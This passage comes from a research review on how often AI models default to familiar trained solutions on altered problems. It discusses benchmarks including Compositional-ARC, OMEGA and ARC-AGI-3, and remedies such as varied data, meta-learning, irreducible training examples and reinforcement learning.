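The models in ReasoningTrap's main comparison date from early 2025 or before, and the newer tests use different problems. Fascendini and colleagues ran their riddle experiment without extended thinking, so it doesn't show whether reasoning leads back to the familiar solution. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) compared models with and without extended thinking on 100 trick questions, such as whether to walk or drive when returning a rental car to an office across the street. Thinking raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 70.7 to 74.0 percent and Claude Opus 4.6's from 77.3 to 80.3 percent. With only 100 questions, gains this small are weak evidence that thinking helps. The questions also aren't altered versions of known problems, so a wrong answer may come from a general habit, such as recommending a walk for short distances, rather than from repeating a particular solution.

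A closer test comes from atmospheric science. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) changed one condition in textbook problems so that the standard method no longer worked. Before testing, they calculated the answer that the standard method would give. The models had to write a program that computed their answer, so the researchers could recognise the standard method's answer by its exact value, without a judge or a measure of text similarity.

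Researchers tested nine model configurations, some with reasoning on and some with it off. On altered problems whose original version the model could solve, the failure rate ranged from 36 percent for the weakest configuration to 3 percent for the strongest. Turning reasoning on reduced these failures for every model but didn't eliminate them. In the clearest case, seven of the nine configurations returned exactly the number the researchers had predicted.

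Jang and colleagues found the opposite for Qwen3, and the difference in problems may be part of the reason. Many of ReasoningTrap's altered problems are easier than the originals, so extra thinking helps little and can lead the model away from a simple answer. In the atmospheric problems, the changed condition often requires a more careful method, such as dropping an approximation outside the range where it holds, and thinking can help a model find that method.

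Ran and colleagues also found a case that resembles the failure p-pass@1 was meant to isolate. A model correctly described a quantity in its program's comments as an average over a layer of air, but used it in the calculation as if it were a flow at the surface.

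## What makes models less likely to fall back on trained solutions?

Models solve more new combinations after training on a wide variety of tasks, on rules that keep changing, or on examples that have no shorter solution. But few of these experiments measured how often models fall back on trained solutions. Most measured accuracy on new tasks, which only puts an upper limit on how often this happens. A model that gets 95 percent of new cases right can fall back on a trained solution in at most 5 percent. If a model improves from 0 to 20 percent, it could still be doing so in the other 80 percent. The main exception is an experiment with grid puzzles, in which the researchers sorted wrong answers by the rule each answer followed.

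### More varied tasks and larger models

In COGITAO, neither more data nor larger networks closed the accuracy gap. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, found that both helped, even in plain networks with no special design. They made each task by adding up a few modules, which are matrices of numbers:

f(x) = Ω ReLU(Σ<sub>k</sub> z<sub>k</sub>Θ<sub>k</sub>x)

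Here x is a list of input numbers, Θ<sub>k</sub> is the matrix of module k, z<sub>k</sub> is its weight, ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and Ω is an output matrix shared by all tasks. The network receives x and a description of the task, and has to output f(x). The researchers trained it on some combinations of modules and tested it on others.

When each task used up to three of 16 modules, the networks reached an R² between 0.95 and 1.00 on the held-out tasks. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always guesses the average. The result held for six ways of describing the task, including a sentence in ordinary language and a few worked examples. Scores rose with the number of training tasks and, given enough data, with the size of the network. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks.

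Redhardt and colleagues also offer a reason to expect this. They proved that a network can approximate every task in such a family with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. A network that stores each task separately has to grow exponentially. With many modules, the general solution is therefore far more compact than the memorised one.

The researchers measured how close the model's outputs were to the right answer, but did not compare wrong outputs with those of trained tasks. An R² of 1.00 rules out falling back on a trained solution, but 0.95 may not fully rule it out, because two tasks that share two of their three modules can have similar outputs.

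Variety is the most likely explanation for the conflict with COGITAO. Choosing three modules out of 16 gives 560 combinations even before the weights vary, while the COGITAO networks trained on about ten sequences. When Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues went from 100,000 to 1 million examples, they added grids but no new sequences. A network can easily store ten sequences separately, and neither more parameters nor more grids make that harder. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) also found, in controlled experiments on images, that generalisation to new combinations depended on the diversity of the training data and that more data alone was not enough.

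The setups differ in other ways too. A sum of modules has no order, so the networks never had to tell "move up, then rotate" from its reverse. The networks also saw new examples throughout training instead of repeating a fixed set. Finally, R² gives credit for near misses that grid accuracy scores as zero.

Redhardt and colleagues note that every module must appear in training and that no group of modules may appear only in isolation from the others. COGITAO's test with moving up, rotating and mirroring meets both conditions, because the networks saw mirroring combined with each of the other two operations. A violation of these conditions therefore can't explain the networks' results on this test.

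A direct test would be to train COGITAO's networks on all 28 operations and several hundred of the 784 possible pairs, then test them on the remaining pairs. The test would have to cover a wide range of training variety, because the improvement may come suddenly. In experiments with random tables of 50 symbols, Chang and colleagues saw accuracy on new combinations go from failure to complete success at around 20,000 training examples. A researcher who stopped at half that number could have concluded that more data did not help.

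### Rules that change during training

If "green" always means "move right" in the training data, a network can store that fact and never learn to look it up. In 2023, Lake and Baroni introduced meta-learning for compositionality, a method for language that prevents this by changing the rules from one training example to the next. *Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to coloured shapes on a 10-by-10 grid.

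Each training example is an "episode" with its own rules. In one episode, L-shaped objects might rotate, green objects might move right, and any object that shares the grid with a grey marker might grow to the left. The network first gets 12 solved grids, two for each rule alone and two for each pair of rules, such as a green L that both rotates and moves. It then gets a green L on a grid with the marker and has to apply all three rules at once. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the correct grid more likely, and also requires it to reproduce the 12 solved grids. In the next episode, green might mean "mirror", so the network can do well consistently only by working out the rules from the examples.

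The researchers trained a network with 5.7 million parameters on about 83,000 episodes. Five kinds of operation can form ten triples, and in training the network never had to combine the operations in two of these triples. It correctly answered 78.3 percent of queries with these two triples. Average accuracy across four choices of held-out triples was 86.7 percent.

Mondorf and colleagues also checked whether each wrong answer came from applying only one or two of the three rules. This is close to a stubbornness score, except that the simpler rules come from the examples in the episode. The table compares the small network with general language models and with two models specialised in grid puzzles. Test-time training means fine-tuning a model on the solved grids in the test episodes before it answers. All figures are percentages, and the last column is calculated from the published results.

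| Model | Correct | Errors that follow a simpler rule | All outputs that wrongly follow a simpler rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 12 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.7 | 34 | 33 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 0.5 | 44 | 44 |
| Llama 3B, specialised | 0.9 | 30 | 30 |
| with test-time training | 73.7 | 73 | 19 |
| Mistral 8B, specialised | 0.7 | 82 | 82 |
| with test-time training | 78.2 | 77 | 17 |
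| Small network, meta-learning | 78.3 | 13 | 3 |

Test-time training cut the Mistral model's familiar answers from 82 to 17 percent of all outputs, although most of its remaining errors were familiar answers. The small network was about as accurate but gave familiar answers only 3 percent of the time. Two remedies with similar accuracy can therefore leave different amounts of defaulting, which can't be seen from accuracy alone.

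The 3 percent figure may be too low. Most of the small network's errors had the right colour but the wrong shape, and applying a triple of operations from training instead of the one in the episode would often produce this kind of error. Mondorf and colleagues could check this by applying the eight trained triples to each query.

They also trained a similar network in the ordinary way, with one fixed set of rules. It learned more than 99 percent of its training examples but solved none of the 20 new combinations it was tested on, and they concluded that ordinary training does not encourage this kind of generalisation. The comparison is too uneven to support that, because the ordinary network had 1,260 training examples while the other had about 83,000 episodes with ten queries each. A score of 0 out of 20 is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 15 percent. COGITAO makes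 the conclusion more plausible, because its networks trained on up to a million examples of a few fixed sequences and still failed on most new pairs.

The method needs suitable examples for each new set of rules. When Mondorf and colleagues left out the pairs and showed only single rules, average accuracy fell from 86.7 to 21.0 percent, though results differed widely between the four versions of the test. When they left out the single rules instead, it fell only to 75.3 percent. The network had mainly learned to go from combining two rules to combining three, which is a smaller step than combining rules it has only seen alone.

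### Examples with no shorter solution

A training example meant to teach a model to combine operations may have a simpler solution. Mirroring a grid left to right and then top to bottom is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees, so a model can solve an example like this with a single operation. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) tests whether removing such examples helps language models. The models see pairs of input and output grids and must write a program that turns each input into its output, drawing from a set of 119 basic operations.

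The researchers required a good example to meet two conditions. First, no shorter program may compute the same function, which excludes the double mirroring but allows "recolour, then rotate". Second, every shorter program must fail on at least one of the grids shown. "Recolour, then rotate" fails this second condition if it is applied only to solid squares, for instance, because recolouring alone then fits every grid the model is shown.

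The table gives the share of two-step problems that an 8-billion-parameter model solved after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, it solved none.

| Training programs | Grids rule out shorter programs | Grids chosen without this check |
|---|---|---|
| No shorter equivalent | 18.3% | 6.9% |
| Shorter equivalent exists | 0.6% | 0.1% |

With 250 good examples, the share rose to 33.6 percent. The solved problems covered 139 pairs of operations, so the model had not simply memorised a few pairs. Increasing the number of one-step examples from 550 to 1,000 had little effect.

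These results fit the shortcut explanation well. If a model can solve every training example in one step, nothing in training requires it to learn to take two. Pruthi and colleagues made a similar point about tests, where a model can look as if it composes because it was trained on an equivalent sequence.

Ma and Anand go further and say that examples with shorter solutions destroy what the good ones teach. They base this on an experiment in which they replaced good examples with bad ones, keeping the total at 100. As the share of bad examples rose from 16 to 77 percent, the share of problems solved fell from 14.7 to 3.6 percent. But the number of good examples also fell, from about 84 to 23, which could explain the drop in problems solved even if the bad examples did no harm. Adding bad examples to a fixed number of good ones would show whether they do.

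We can learn almost nothing about defaulting from the scores, because a problem counts as solved if any one of 64 programs passes. If all the problems were equally hard, a score of 18.3 percent would require only about 0.3 percent of the programs to be right. The other 99.7 percent could all be familiar one-step solutions. Counting how many of the failed programs have the same effect as a single operation would measure defaulting directly.

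The gains also barely extended to longer programs. Adding 500 three-step examples raised the share of three-step problems solved from 1.0 to 10.6 percent, but the share of four-step problems solved rose only from 1.4 to 2.4 percent.

### Reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning shows a model the right solutions, while reinforcement learning lets it try many and rewards the ones that work. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable, and Ma and Anand consider the question unresolved for composition.

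In their experiments, reinforcement learning mostly made it easier for a model to find solutions it could already reach. A model fine-tuned only on one-step programs still solved no two-step problems after reinforcement learning, presumably because it never produced a correct two-step program that could earn a reward. For a model that could already combine steps a little, reinforcement learning added 2.1 percentage points with 64 attempts per problem, but nothing with 256 or more, because the extra attempts alone found the same solutions.

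Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the same question in *OMEGA*, using mathematics problems generated by programs. They distinguished three kinds of generalisation. In exploratory generalisation, the model applies a known method to a harder problem, such as counting rectangles in a 12-sided figure after training on eight-sided ones. In compositional generalisation, it combines two skills practised separately. In transformative generalisation, the practised method no longer works and the model has to find another.

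The equation x<sup>5</sup> + 10x<sup>3</sup> + 20x − 4 = 0 is a good example of the third kind. The practised method is to list the possible rational solutions and try each one, but all the candidates here (±1, ±2 and ±4) fail. Substituting x = t − 2/t turns the equation into a quadratic in t<sup>5</sup>, which gives x = ⁵√8 − ⁵√4, or about 0.196. A model that keeps trying rational numbers is sticking with a practised method that doesn't work, as Luchins's participants did on the extinction problem.

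The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on 1,000 problems for each test. Exploratory generalisation improved most. On one family of logic puzzles, accuracy rose from 30 to 91 percent at the trained difficulty and reached 83 percent on harder puzzles. Training also improved accuracy on separate skills, in one case from 13 to 69 percent, but accuracy on problems that combined two skills typically rose by less than 6 points. In a follow-up analysis, accuracy rose by 7.5 to 15 points when the two skills were closely related.

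Accuracy on the transformative problems often stayed at zero. In one setting it rose by 10 points, but when Sun and colleagues read the solutions, they found that the model still used the old method and succeeded only on simple cases where that method happened to work. Training raised accuracy on familiar matrix-rank problems by 56 points but lowered it on unfamiliar ones from 70 to 40 percent.

That last result suggests that reinforcement learning can increase defaulting. The model could solve most of the unfamiliar problems before training, so training seems to have displaced an ability it had, much as practice does in people. However, Sun and colleagues did not count how many of the new errors used the practised method, and the result comes from one small model and one type of problem.

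### Built-in structure

Another approach is to design a network that has to treat the parts of a task separately. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues studied this in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025), using networks that label the attributes of an image, such as "small", "blue" and "cube". They tested the networks on images with combinations of attributes that did not occur in training.

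They first showed how much the result depends on what counts as new. In the easiest version, every test image shares all but one attribute with some training image. In harder versions, the closest training image may share only one attribute. Across more than 5,000 training runs, accuracy usually fell as the test images became less similar to the training images, even though the amount and variety of training data stayed the same. A network that stores "small cube" as a unit can still label a new small blue cube if training included small cubes in other colours, but it fails if training included no small cubes.

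The most thorough remedy is to give each attribute its own sub-network, which can increase the number of parameters by 600 percent. Camposampiero and colleagues propose a smaller design, Attribute Invariant Networks, that adds 16 percent and improves accuracy by 23.43 percent over standard networks. They measured whether all the labels were right, but not how often a wrong answer named a combination from training. The approach also requires knowing the attributes in advance and having a label for each, which is realistic for coloured shapes but not for most of what people ask language models.

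A built-in structure can also improve a network's score without the network learning anything it can reuse. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025), in *Disassociating Performance from Compositional Feature Learning*, trained networks to move or rotate a single shape on a grid. The training data included four of the eight combinations of shape, colour and action. Three standard networks and one designed to detect objects failed on the other four combinations.

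The researchers then built two networks whose last internal layer can be displayed as a picture. The networks were the same except that one had an extra feature designed to suit one of the two tasks. This network was almost perfect on new combinations in that task, but the pictures showed no separate, reusable representations of shapes and actions. The feature also made the network worse at tasks it did not suit.

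Dimitriadis and Samothrakis also apply this criticism to meta-learning. In their view, Lake and Baroni's network may have learned the range of tasks that the generator can produce, which does not require it to compose. The same could be true of the network in Compositional-ARC, which saw tens of thousands of episodes from one generator. Whether the network composes hardly matters to someone who only needs answers within that range, since it does give fewer familiar answers there, but it matters for predicting what the network will do with a sixth operation.

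### New games mistaken for old ones

Large language models already have the varied training that seems to help small networks, but that training also gives them many more familiar solutions to fall back on. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) tests them on purpose-built games. The model receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can choose from a few unnamed actions. It gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal.

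Early results included clear cases of models falling back on trained solutions. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, examined 160 recorded games by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The models scored 0.43 and 0.18 percent respectively on the benchmark. They repeatedly mistook new games for known ones, including Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. GPT-5.5 treated a game about matching keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, and spent its moves testing that idea.

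Models also carried over mistakes from one level to the next. Opus 4.7 cleared the first level of one game in 37 actions while working from the wrong theory that a click teleported its character. The mistake didn't matter on such a simple level, but on the second level the model kept using a version of the same theory and never recovered. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes another agent that cleared a level using a theory of "pushable boxes" and failed the next by relying on it again.

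ARC Prize gives no count of how often any of this happened. GPT-5.5 was also reasoning in a special mode that prompted it to describe how it interpreted the game, which may have encouraged comparisons with known games. Such comparisons are useful when they fit. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) points out that knowledge of video games makes it possible to solve a new one in a few hundred moves, but that a wrong idea about the game leads to actions that seem to confirm it.

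The best models have since scored much higher. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game. With this harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. With a second harness, which uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, it scored 99.9 percent. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7, while several smaller models were still below 6 percent.

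These scores are hard to reach while defaulting to trained solutions, because they depend on how many actions the model takes as well as whether it finishes. In one set of runs with the second harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 percent of levels. A model that spent long stretches playing Breakout could not have done that, although it might have started with a wrong guess and quickly dropped it.

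The gap between the harnesses suggests that memory was part of the problem. A model that loses the reasoning behind its last move can return to an idea it has already rejected. In *Schema* (2026), models write a game's rules as a program, and checking the program's predictions against what happens also made them better at adapting to new situations. GPT-6 Astra wrote a similar tool for itself when it had access to code.

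Scores may also have risen because the games have become less new to the models. *Schema* reports that models whose training data end before the benchmark's release still score at most 30 percent with the basic harness. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) warns that newer models may have seen the 25 public games in training. The official scores come from games that ARC Prize does not publish, so the models can't simply have memorised those. But developers can train models on similar games, which The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* considers a plausible reason for an earlier jump in scores. Models trained this way might have learned how to explore an unknown game, or they might know enough similar games that a familiar solution usually fits.

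Success at new games also doesn't show how these models handle a famous problem with one detail changed. ARC Prize designed its games not to resemble anything specific, but an altered riddle strongly suggests the wrong answer. The riddle experiment by Fascendini and colleagues used models older than GPT-6 Astra, and even those differed widely on the altered riddles.

### Proofs by new methods

Research mathematics provides the strongest evidence that AI systems can go beyond known solutions. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximation methods is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computer science. No proof was known before, so the system could not have recalled one. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz,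 a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

This disproves the claim that AI systems can only repeat trained solutions, but it doesn't show how often they fall back on them, because a published proof is a success picked from an unknown number of attempts. The system might have tried familiar arguments thousands of times before it found a new one that worked, just as Ma and Anand's models needed only one correct program out of 64.

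Mathematics also makes it easy to discard attempts that reuse familiar methods. A computer can check one version of OpenAI's proof step by step, and an old argument that doesn't fit the new problem fails such a check. Most altered problems have no such check. In the atmospheric science tests by Ran and colleagues, for example, a program could run without errors and still return the standard method's wrong answer, so a check helps only if it tests the condition that has changed.
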